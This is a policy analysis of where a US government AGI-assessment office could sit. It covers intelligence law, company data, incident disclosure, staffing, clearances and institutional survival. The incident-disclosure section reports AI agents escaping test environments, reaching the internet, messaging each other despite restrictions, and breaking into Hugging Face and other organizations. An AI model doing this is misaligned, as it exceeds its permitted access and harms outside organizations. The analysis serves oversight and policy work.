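An intelligence agency cannot spy on a US company to get data the company won't share. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333, which still sets the main rules for intelligence collection, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about US persons only in permitted categories and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. They may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

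A CIA officer therefore could not recruit an OpenAI engineer to find out how many chips the company had ordered. The NSA could not target the company's email without a court order, which would require probable cause that the company was an agent of a foreign power. A strong interest in knowing when AI research will be automated would not be enough to get the order.

The rules do allow analysts to read system cards, company blogs and financial filings, and to accept anything a company volunteers, which is why the NSA can test models under the June order. Agencies can also investigate foreign spies who try to steal model files, and can warn the companies involved. If the NSA intercepted Chinese officials discussing an unreleased American model, analysts could keep the message as foreign intelligence, although their reports would normally hide the company's name from readers who did not need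 it.

ControlAI's warning that legal limits would hamper an AI institute inside an intelligence agency is therefore right about companies that do not cooperate, but overstates the problem for those that do. If a company refused to provide data, Commerce officials could consider a compulsory survey. CIA analysts would have to go without the data or ask another agency to obtain it.

### How companies measure automated research

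Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

The figures give very different forecasts depending on how an analyst extends them. If we take the February share as 1 percent and assume it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, Claude will lead 51 percent of the work in February 2027. But new technology often spreads along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds grow by a constant factor in each period. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose about 35-fold, from 1:99 to 26:74, and another such increase would bring the share to 92 percent by the same date. An assessor with monthly figures could soon tell whether the straight line or the S-curve fitted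 better.

If the measure is faulty, better arithmetic would not fix it. A model that judges other models' work might count a confident plan as leadership. Claude may also have led only the easier work. The company has reasons to overstate or understate the figure, because a high one impresses investors but alarms the public.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In early September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The trade site Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. These figures don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had automated more of its research.

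CAISI or an embedded evaluator could make the figures comparable by drawing 200 research tasks at random from each company and having the same experts judge who led each one, without knowing which company it came from. If the true share were 26 percent, the sample estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of it. But the companies would have to show outsiders what their researchers work on, which they have more reason to guard than almost anything else.

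### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

Several AI companies' agents entered outside systems in 2026, and the dates show how long officials and the public might wait for bad news.

| Event | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models escape a test environment and reach the internet | By May 26 | August, in full on August 26 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 |
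| Anthropic models break into three organizations during tests | From April | July 30 |

The May escape is the most troubling of these. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed it at the time. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. An assessor told of the escape in May would have known roughly two months sooner that unreleased models could get out of their test environment and were trying to message one another despite restrictions.

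Most of the delay in July was the time OpenAI took to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an outside AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI traced the breach to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. A legal deadline that started on the day of discovery would not have led to earlier disclosure.

Incident reporting might have helped in May, but only with a broad definition of an incident. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the May escape was neither. Forecasters need reports of near misses because the early signs of a new ability may not harm anyone.

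It is not publicly known which federal agency first heard about the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A person familiar with the matter said the contact had continued since OpenAI learned of the breach. Neither account names an agency, and the FBI declined to comment for Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. It is also unclear whether CAISI, which had an agreement with OpenAI, learned of the attack before the public did, or whether any agency knew of Anthropic's three breaches before July 30.

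Some agencies found out because the agents had reached their websites. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity. Newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce and Education departments were affected. Commerce is the parent department of CAISI, whose job includes testing for this kind of behavior. OpenAI said it would generally withhold the names of affected organizations, so an assessor could not compile a full list from public sources.

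### Trust or compulsion

People who favor voluntary reporting argue that companies speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. CAISI obtained unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and a company might hesitate to give such models to a regulator. The fear of punishment is realistic, since the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer that expects a test to lead to a suspension has a reason to delay it, and lawyers tend to answer compulsory questions as narrowly as they can.

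Aviation gives this argument some support. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their mistakes confidentially, but many distrusted a program run by their regulator. NASA, which could not punish them, took over the reports the next year, and the system still operates. But NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, while an assessor with data from five AI companies could hardly describe a training run without revealing which company ran it.

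Supporters of mandatory reporting reply that companies will volunteer only information that does them little harm. A company might publish a figure on automated research because it can attract investors, but withhold early news of an escaped model because it would prompt an investigation. A mandate can also help a company that is willing to be open, because its rivals would have to disclose the same facts and could not gain an advantage by withholding them. Aviation also supports this side, since the law requires airlines to report accidents, no matter how well the voluntary system works for lesser mistakes.

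The government could test the disagreement by checking how often companies had already told CAISI about incidents involving AI agents that outsiders discovered. If outsiders discovered 20 incidents in a year, and companies had already reported 15 of them, voluntary reporting would have caught an estimated 75 percent. The true rate would probably be lower, because outsiders mostly notice large incidents, which companies find hardest to hide. Officials could repeat the count after New York's law takes effect to see whether the rate rises.

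CAISI could run a more direct check by asking its five partners for confidential estimates of their computing power in 2029 and comparing the answers with chip orders and power contracts. If all five replied and their estimates roughly matched the orders and contracts, a compulsory survey would add little. If two refused, or gave figures that their power contracts could not support, the case for using Section 705 would be much stronger.

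The Commerce Department is best placed to try both voluntary requests and legal requirements. CAISI could keep asking companies for explanations and judgments, which are hard to extract by subpoena. If Section 705 remained in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security could require figures on chips and planned computing. Companies would need to believe that what they told CAISI in confidence would not reach the bureau, which also enforces export controls against them. An assessment office in the Pentagon, an intelligence agency or a national laboratory could use the same data only if Commerce was allowed to share it, so CAISI's agreements would need to include companies' consent to that sharing from the start.

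## Who could hire the staff and combine secret with proprietary information

Even if companies let the Commerce Department share their data, an assessment office would still need people who could interpret it and permission to combine it with intelligence on China. Higher salaries would solve only part of the staffing problem. Rules on clearances, shareholdings and secrets would also determine who could join the team and what its members could tell one another.

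### A team of fifteen

A staff about the size of the old ONA could study whether AI will soon do most AI research and how that would change the US position against China. Five members might be machine-learning researchers, who would check whether a company's figure for automated research measured what the company claimed. Three China analysts would read Chinese technical papers and compare official targets with what factories were buying. Two economists would estimate how fast each country could put AI to use and whether a shortage of chips or power would slow automated research. The team would also need a director, a statistician to combine the estimates and score old forecasts, a security engineer to judge how well companies guard their model files, and two editors who could cut forty pages to two for a cabinet secretary without dropping the probabilities.

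The intelligence agencies already employ China analysts, economists and editors of this kind, and could lend some. Machine-learning researchers are much scarcer in government. The America First Policy Institute notes that Meta has reportedly offered pay packages of up to $1.5 billion to recruit for its superintelligence project. An assessment office needs people who can tell when researchers of that caliber are exaggerating, but it doesn't need to hire researchers who attract such offers.

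### What each home may pay

Federal law caps pay on the General Schedule, the government's main pay scale, at level IV of a separate scale for senior officials, according to a note to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets that level at $197,200 in its *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). The highest band shown in the Department of Commerce's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) stops at the same figure. The table also includes the range for senior scientists from OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), the rates for temporary advisers from NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026), and the America First Policy Institute's figure for company pay.

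| Route | Highest pay | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Standard scale for most federal professionals |
| Senior technical and scientific posts | $228,000 | $209,600 if the agency lacks a certified appraisal system |
| Salary plus bonuses and awards | $253,100 | OPM must approve the largest bonuses |
| Temporary experts at NIST | About $630 a day | NIST suggests starting lower within each grade |
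| National laboratory staff | No federal pay scale | The Energy Department reviews contractors' pay plans |
| Software engineers at AI companies | Over $500,000 | Median, not a ceiling |

Paying five researchers $500,000 each instead of the General Schedule maximum would cost about $1.5 million more a year, a small sum for an office on the scale of ONA. But an agency can't exceed that maximum just because it has the money. Lower pay also doesn't deter every candidate. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have both recruited skilled technical staff on public salaries.

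OPM can relax the limits by approving bonuses worth half an employee's salary, twice what agencies can offer without its approval, and by allowing "critical position pay" above the usual maximum for selected jobs. OPM's director, who grants these exceptions, is a member of the Super Intelligence Force, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), so an office attached to the Force would have easy access to the director.

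The Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" without following the usual hiring rules, and can pay them more than people in comparable posts. These appointments can last up to five years, long enough to make a three-year forecast and see whether it came true. The intelligence agencies also hire outside the ordinary civil service rules. Congress has let them pay special rates for scarce technical skills, though still far less than AI companies pay.

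CAISI could become better placed to hire the staff. Its parent agency, NIST, can already hire some "critical technical experts", and a Senate bill would extend that authority through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary. The House discussion draft would let CAISI pay such experts more than the General Schedule allows, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. It would also give them suitable work, because the center would compare American and foreign progress toward "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence", according to the draft's full text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). But the draft's two sponsors may be cooperating less. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan is reworking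 another of the pair's AI bills and may advance it without Obernolte.

National laboratories have the most freedom over salaries, because contractors employ nearly all their staff. Federal law caps how much the government will reimburse for each contractor employee's pay, but the cap is above $600,000 a year. The need to keep pay fair within a laboratory is a tighter constraint. If Los Alamos paid five AI forecasters two or three times as much as its senior weapons designers, it might have trouble keeping the designers. A new body that relied on an outside research center would have similar freedom and could face a similar problem.

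Agencies can at least make offers quickly. OPM has authorized them through 2028 to fill technical AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates. In December 2025, it also announced the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years. The program has cohorts of 1,000 and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But a technologist who made a three-year forecast of AI progress would leave before anyone could check it.

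### Borrowing people from AI companies

Temporary exchanges could bring in people who know how AI companies work now. One existing program lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, but not from companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange with the private sector, which the America First Policy Institute wants to extend to AI jobs across the government. The institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Someone paid NIST's top listed rate would earn about $82,000 for 130 days of work.

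These people would have a conflict of interest because they would be judging their own employers. A criminal law bars federal employees, including most temporary ones, from taking part in particular matters that would affect their own finances or their outside employer's. A forecast for the whole economy might be general enough to fall outside that law, but a comparison of five AI companies probably would not be. Permanent recruits can sell their shares, but they may give up more money than they would earn in decades of government work. They can also stay out of matters that affect their former company, but they would then be of little use to a team that studies it.

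The law on the Pentagon's exchange also bars visitors from seeing trade secrets or other nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their own company, so an engineer on loan from Google could not read OpenAI's computing plans. Congress is considering more safeguards for temporary staff elsewhere. The Senate bill includes research-security rules for fellows from outside the federal government, and the House draft has a section on certifying and auditing them.

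Visitors could safely help before any company's data arrived. They might design the method for sampling research tasks, point out ways a company could inflate its figures, and then leave. Permanent staff would have to analyze the results.

### Three sets of rules for secrets

The team might want to write that Chinese developers have enough chips to repeat an American company's latest training run within a year. The evidence about China might come from an intercepted message and the evidence about the company from its confidential report, and different legal restrictions would apply to each source.

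The agency that intercepted the message would classify it under an executive order, probably as top secret. It would also mark it as sensitive compartmented information, a category that protects intelligence sources and methods. To read the message, an analyst needs a top-secret clearance, approval for that category and a work-related reason. The analyst must also work in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room that officials have approved as secure against eavesdropping, and use a network separate from the public internet. The agency can often require others to get its consent before they pass the message on.

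The company's report is proprietary and normally unclassified. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential business information. The Supreme Court widened that exemption in 2019 by ruling that agencies need not show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. But the exemption does not let agencies withhold information from Congress, and companies may soon worry more about its committees. Lau and colleagues note that incoming Democratic chairs have promised oversight of AI companies.

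An analyst who puts a secret fact and a company's proprietary fact in the same sentence has to follow the rules for both. This is lawful, and the intelligence agencies have a standard marking for proprietary information. However, the company's engineers, who could best tell whether the analyst had misread their report, probably would not be allowed to read the sentence.

Nuclear weapons data falls under a third system. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. An AI model could conceivably generate such data on a company's computer, though courts have never settled how far the government can control restricted data that private citizens produce. The Energy Department grants its own clearance, called Q, for the most sensitive material. The Defense Department can give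 its own cleared staff access to restricted data, but people from most other agencies need the Energy Department's approval.

| Home | Foreign intelligence | Nuclear weapons data | Company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Yes | Yes, for staff it clears | Yes, under contracts and agreements |
| Intelligence community | Yes | Mainly through the Energy Department | What companies volunteer |
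| CAISI | At other agencies' sites | With the Energy Department's approval | Yes, under existing agreements |
| Weapons laboratories | Yes, through their intelligence units | Yes | Yes, under research agreements |
| New body | Once it has secure rooms and cleared staff | With the Energy Department's approval | Once companies sign agreements |

No law reserves all three kinds of secret for one department, but the weapons laboratories are the best equipped today to hold all three in one place. They already sign cooperative research agreements, under which the government may not disclose a partner's trade secrets. Companies would need to read the terms carefully, because most laboratory employees work for contractors and the Trade Secrets Act may not cover them.

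Being able to hold all three kinds of information matters less than it first appears, because to forecast AI research the team needs to know how much a model would help a weapons designer, but not how the weapon works. A laboratory could test the model and report the result without the restricted details.

CAISI would mainly need a secure room for reading intelligence. Building and approving one can take a year or more, and the Federation of American Scientists relays reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling", so borrowing a room from another agency would be quicker. The much larger facility in the federation's plan is for holding model files, which an assessment team that works from test results and computing plans does not need. The plan cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that neither existing data centers nor AI companies are secure enough to stop a determined state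 from stealing those files.

That also spares a Pentagon team from a shortage of classified computers. According to the America First Policy Institute, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 advanced chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of no other part of the department with as much computing power on classified networks. The federation's minimum for evaluating models is a cluster about five times that size, but a forecaster could do most of the necessary arithmetic on an ordinary computer.

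### Eight months for a clearance

Contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first top-secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people who work with classified information. Officials spend 20 days starting the case, 97 investigating the applicant and 126 deciding the result. A first secret-level clearance takes 197 days. An analyst who applied on January 1, 2027 would get a top-secret clearance around September 1 if the case took the average time, more than a fifth of the way through a three-year forecast period. Approval for compartmented information could take longer.

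Other official figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) gives averages of 205 days for top secret clearances and 92 for secret. These averages also combine soldiers, civil servants and contractors, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out, and there are enough soldiers to change the result. The underlying data may also be poor. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on a recruitment company's blog, cites a congressional watchdog's finding that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

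A new office can shorten the wait for clearances by hiring people who already have them. Within the Defense Department, officials take up to two days to accept the existing vetting of someone who moves to a new organization, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026). About 80 percent of workers across the government can start before their vetting is complete, although the council warns that its data are partial. A researcher without a clearance could spend the months of waiting on public evidence and company data. Waits could grow, however, because pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by midyear.

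The government generally grants security clearances only to US citizens. The America First Policy Institute describes the staff of AI developers as mostly foreign nationals. If that is correct, a fully classified team would exclude most of the people with direct experience of frontier AI. Most federal civil service jobs also require citizenship, so CAISI could not solve this problem by keeping its work unclassified. The national laboratories do employ noncitizens on unclassified projects.

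### What secrecy gains and loses

Secrecy has benefits for an AGI assessment. Without it, the team could not use an informant in a Chinese company, and an American company might not disclose how many chips it plans to buy. Publishing the full analysis could also reveal to Chinese officials which weaknesses the United States had noticed.

Fewer people can find mistakes in a test when it is secret. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass after making a serious error on the way. Outside researchers can find this flaw when they can inspect a test and its records, but a similar flaw in a secret test could survive until one of the few people with access noticed it.

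Secret information also does not guarantee a better forecast. From 2011 to 2015, the intelligence agencies' research arm ran a tournament in which volunteers predicted world events from public information. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best volunteers had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. His source was a participant in the project, so the figure alone is weak evidence. The questions were also short-range, often about the next few months, so the volunteers' success may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2030.

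Outside review can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic aims. Officials had picked members who saw Moscow as a greater threat than the agency did, and several of the panel's alarming claims about Soviet weapons proved wrong. An AGI panel would be no more useful than Team B if all its members expected superintelligence by 2028, or if they all thought it impossible.

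Officials concede that they classify too much. In a 2022 letter to two senators, Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that flaws in the classification system undermined national security by making it harder to share information. An interagency panel that hears appeals over classified documents has released additional text in roughly three-quarters of the documents it has ruled on. This suggests that the first official to classify a document often protects more than the government needs to. The figure can't be applied to all secrets, though, because people appeal only when they expect to find something, and many of the documents are decades old.

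The 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how secrecy can leave Congress and the public less informed. The government published a short version that acknowledged some disagreement about the aluminum tubes but did not reveal that the doubters included the Energy Department's specialists. It also dropped many phrases that expressed uncertainty. Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but reportedly few did. An AGI assessment could lose its caveats in the same way if officials wrote the public version last and treated it as a summary.

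Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries that the administration is already treating AI safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". His argument is strongest for questions such as job losses, on which most of the evidence is already public. It is weaker for questions such as how many smuggled chips are in China, because an explanation might expose the informant who supplied the figure.

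The team could reduce the conflict by writing the public forecast first. Members without clearances would give a probability and their reasons, which outside researchers would criticize. Cleared members would then read the intelligence and record how far it changed the forecast. If the public forecast gave Chinese developers a 30 percent chance of automating most of their AI research by the end of 2029, and the secret evidence raised that only to 35 percent, the office could do most of its work in the open. A jump to 60 percent would justify much more secrecy. The office might have to keep the size of the change secret, but it would learn how useful its classified sources were.

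Outsiders with clearances could check the rest. The federation wants the Government Accountability Office to review an enlarged CAISI after three years, and the National Academies to study whether CAISI's technical work is sound. Since about 1960, the government has taken advice on defense from JASON, a group of academic scientists that includes people with clearances.

### Where each home would get stuck

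The Pentagon could begin with cleared China analysts and secure rooms, and hire machine-learning researchers as highly qualified experts. If the researchers arrived without clearances in January 2027, they could not fully work with the analysts until about September. They would also have no right to read what companies had told CAISI unless the companies had agreed. Until then, the Pentagon team could describe China's computing power in detail, but America's much more vaguely.

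An intelligence agency would finish the half of the assessment on China soonest, perhaps in a few months, since its analysts already have access to the sources. It would have trouble checking the technical reasoning, because company engineers and university researchers without clearances could not read the draft, and the agency could not hire the many AI researchers who are not citizens. The agency might therefore tell the president that Chinese developers had found a way to train models with half the chips, even though no one who trains such models had reviewed the claim.

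CAISI's staff could start on the American half of the assessment at once, because they already test American companies' models and can hold proprietary information. They would have trouble when the forecast depended on smuggled chips or unreleased Chinese models. Two or three cleared analysts on loan, with a secure room at another agency, could supply intelligence on both long before CAISI finished its own secure room. The analysts could not tell uncleared colleagues what the intelligence contained, so at least one of CAISI's machine-learning researchers would need a clearance to check how they used it.

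Secrecy rules would cause the least trouble at a weapons laboratory. Scientists there could compare a classified estimate of Chinese chips with a company's confidential training plans, if the company had agreed to let the laboratory's contractor see them. The laboratory would be short of economists and China specialists but could pay enough to hire them. It would still need researchers who had recently trained frontier models, and those who held shares in an AI company or hoped to return to one would have the same conflicts of interest as in Washington.

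A new body would be delayed at first because it would have neither secure rooms nor agreements with companies. The White House could lend it space and agencies could lend it cleared analysts, so a small group might start work within weeks. Machine-learning researchers would arrive last because they would have to sell their shares and wait for clearances, so people who had never trained a large model would probably write most of the first report.

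## Whose findings would reach decisions, and which office would last

The first report would be useful only if officials read it before making the decisions it was meant to inform. An AGI assessment bears most directly on decisions about export controls, the defense budget, security rules for AI companies and talks with China. Different officials make these decisions, so an office can work closely with one of them and have little contact with the others.

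### Who decides

In December 2025, after weeks of discussion with advisers, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Commerce Department then sent the license applications to the State, Energy and Defense departments, Firstpost reported. An assessor in the Pentagon or the Energy Department who raised doubts at that stage would have been commenting on a choice the president had already made.

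Trump argued that the sales would weaken Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for their products. Critics expected the chips to strengthen China's military and erode the US lead in AI. The sales could have both effects. An assessor could have given the advisers an estimate to debate by projecting Chinese developers' computing power in 2028 with and without the sales.

Six months later, on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a much faster decision when he signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person used its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, cites reports that another US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off the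 models for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the restriction at the end of June.

No other department reviewed the letter before it went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that such letters do not need the approvals required for licenses. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). It is unclear how much CAISI's work shaped the letter, but analysts in Commerce at least had a chance to influence it, while analysts in the Pentagon might not have known about it until it was public.

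CAISI has less influence over the voluntary reviews of new models that Trump ordered that same June. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries were to design the framework and had to consult Commerce, acting through NIST, among other offices. The NSA's director, not Commerce, decides which models qualify. Broad, binding security rules would probably need an act of Congress. The administration has preferred what Trump calls "self-policing", the approach of the September accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

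Forecasts can easily arrive too late to affect the defense budget. The defense secretary settles the department's request over many months, the White House adjusts it, and Congress decides what to fund. The Pentagon's AI steering committee must report by January 31, 2027, almost certainly too late to shape the request for fiscal 2028. Congress could still use the report to change that request. Otherwise, the report would first affect spending in fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028.

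Trump conducts the talks with China himself, with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Before a meeting planned for Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. An assessment could help Trump judge what such exchanges are worth.

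The table gives a rough count of the hand-offs on the shortest official route from each office's head to the person who decides. One hand-off means the head can deliver the finding directly.

| Home | Commerce secretary (export controls) | Defense secretary (budget request) | NSA director (models to review) | President (talks with China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONA with its former rank | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
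| National Intelligence Council | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CAISI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Weapons laboratory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| White House office | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The intelligence council has a short route to the NSA's director because he helps approve its estimates. CAISI's route is one step shorter in every column as long as Arvind Raman runs both CAISI and NIST. The White House office's findings would pass through the chief of staff or the national security adviser.

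Officials can soften or delay a finding at every hand-off. If each official passed on an unwelcome finding intact 80 percent of the time, it would get through three hand-offs intact only about half the time. A finding can also reach the right person without affecting a decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security added no companies to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think tank's count cited by S&P Global. During those months, an estimate naming a Chinese chip smuggler might have had little effect on the list.

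### The risk of being close to the president

Senior officials are more likely to read the work of an office near them, but they can also punish that office. The National Intelligence Council's leaders lost their jobs in 2025 soon after the council issued a judgment that contradicted the president.

In March of that year Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century wartime law, to deport alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua without the usual legal process. He claimed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was overseeing an invasion by the gang. On April 7 the council judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with Tren de Aragua and was not directing its operations in the United States. The council also included FBI analysts' view that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence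 leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

ODNI released the assessment in May after a Freedom of Information Act request. About a week later, Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. She also moved the council's offices from the CIA to ODNI, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*.

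Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the two "Biden holdovers" who had "politicized intelligence". Gabbard's office said in an email that they had opposed Trump, but it gave no examples, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, accused Gabbard of removing them over a report the administration found inconvenient. Lillis wrote in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US* that it was not clear whether the assessment and the dismissals were connected.

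The timing makes a connection plausible but does not prove one. Gabbard was also pursuing leaks, and parts of the assessment had reached the press before its release. She argued that officials who leak put their own judgment above that of the elected president. This is a reasonable complaint about leaks, but it does not apply to a judgment analysts delivered through official channels. Her office could have greatly strengthened its case by identifying a biased passage.

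Like the rejection of *Global Trends*, the dismissals could make AGI analysts more cautious, whatever Gabbard's motive. A former colleague described Collins as "a real China expert", so a dispute unrelated to China deprived the council of knowledge that an AGI assessment would need.

An office far from the president has more freedom to publish unwelcome findings, but officials can more easily ignore them. A university center could report every year that export controls were failing, and nobody in the Commerce Department would have to reply. Congress tried to avoid both problems by setting up its own assessment office.

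### Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and first funded it in fiscal 1974. OTA's staff studied scientific and technical questions for congressional committees. Twelve members of Congress governed it, split evenly by party and by chamber. It produced about 750 studies on subjects including acid rain, health care, climate change and lie detectors.

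OTA's evenly divided board made it hard for one party to control the studies, but it gave the majority no particular reason to keep paying for them. Conservative critics had complained since 1980 that OTA repeated work done elsewhere, and some members found that its studies came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and then withdrew funding from the office, which some of them thought wasteful and biased against their party. It closed in 1995. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, objected that Congress was cutting off one of its most important arms.

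When it closed, OTA had a budget of $21.9 million and a legal limit of 143 full-time staff. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still legally exists, without money or employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gradually took up the work. It started a small pilot program in 2002 and set up a full technology team in 2019, nearly 25 years after OTA closed. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

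The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created two years after OTA, has survived several changes of majority. By law it estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so members of both parties need its estimates to do their work. Congress could pass any bill without an OTA study. An AGI assessment would be harder to abandon if Congress required officials to consider one before certain decisions, such as approving large sales of AI chips to China.

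### The Pentagon's weapons-testing office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has both a role in decisions and a basis in law. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over faulty weapons, with the Senate voting 91 to 5 in favor. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. No major weapon can go into full production without the office's approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

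Despite these protections, on May 27, 2025, two months after he closed ONA, Hegseth ordered the testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save over $300 million a year, nearly 80 percent of the office's budget of about $377 million.

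Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the staff cut at about 74 percent. Counts of the civilian staff before the order range from 82 people at work to 126 authorized posts, which would make the cut from 63 to 76 percent.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee weapons tests. Remaining staff took on more programs, including some in kinds of warfare they did not know well. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with unrecorded problems. The office had also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to check classified programs.

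The office responded partly by cutting the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO's staffing figures by unit add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The office therefore went from about three programs per post to nearly six, then down to about four if the list stayed the same length.

Staff also feared that the military services would avoid the office's tests by using a faster purchasing route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route in February 2026. A required step protects an office only if officials cannot easily go around it. Export controls have the same weakness. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic used a different legal instrument, which let him act without the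 other departments.

Congress resisted the cuts. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they would be "a reversal of congressional policy". The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. This pressure may have led to the return of 15 civilian posts, though GAO's figures do not establish the cause. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that the department was still not meeting the requirement.

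The office's annual reports are also no longer public. Military Times reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card. A Pentagon official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to assemble the published findings into a picture of US military weaknesses. But many of the reports had been public for years, and foreign governments have probably kept copies. Removing those older reports therefore does more to keep the findings from Americans than from adversaries.

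The testing office still fared better than ONA, which no law required. It kept its director and its legal duties, and lawmakers had grounds to demand that the director rebuild it, although the law had never specified how many people it needed.

### Which protections have worked

Other offices have tested most of the protections that a founder could choose.

| Protection | Where it was tried | What happened |
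|---|---|---|
| Fixed term in the executive branch | FBI director, ten years | Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term |
| Fixed term under Congress | Head of GAO, 15 years | A president cannot dismiss the head alone |
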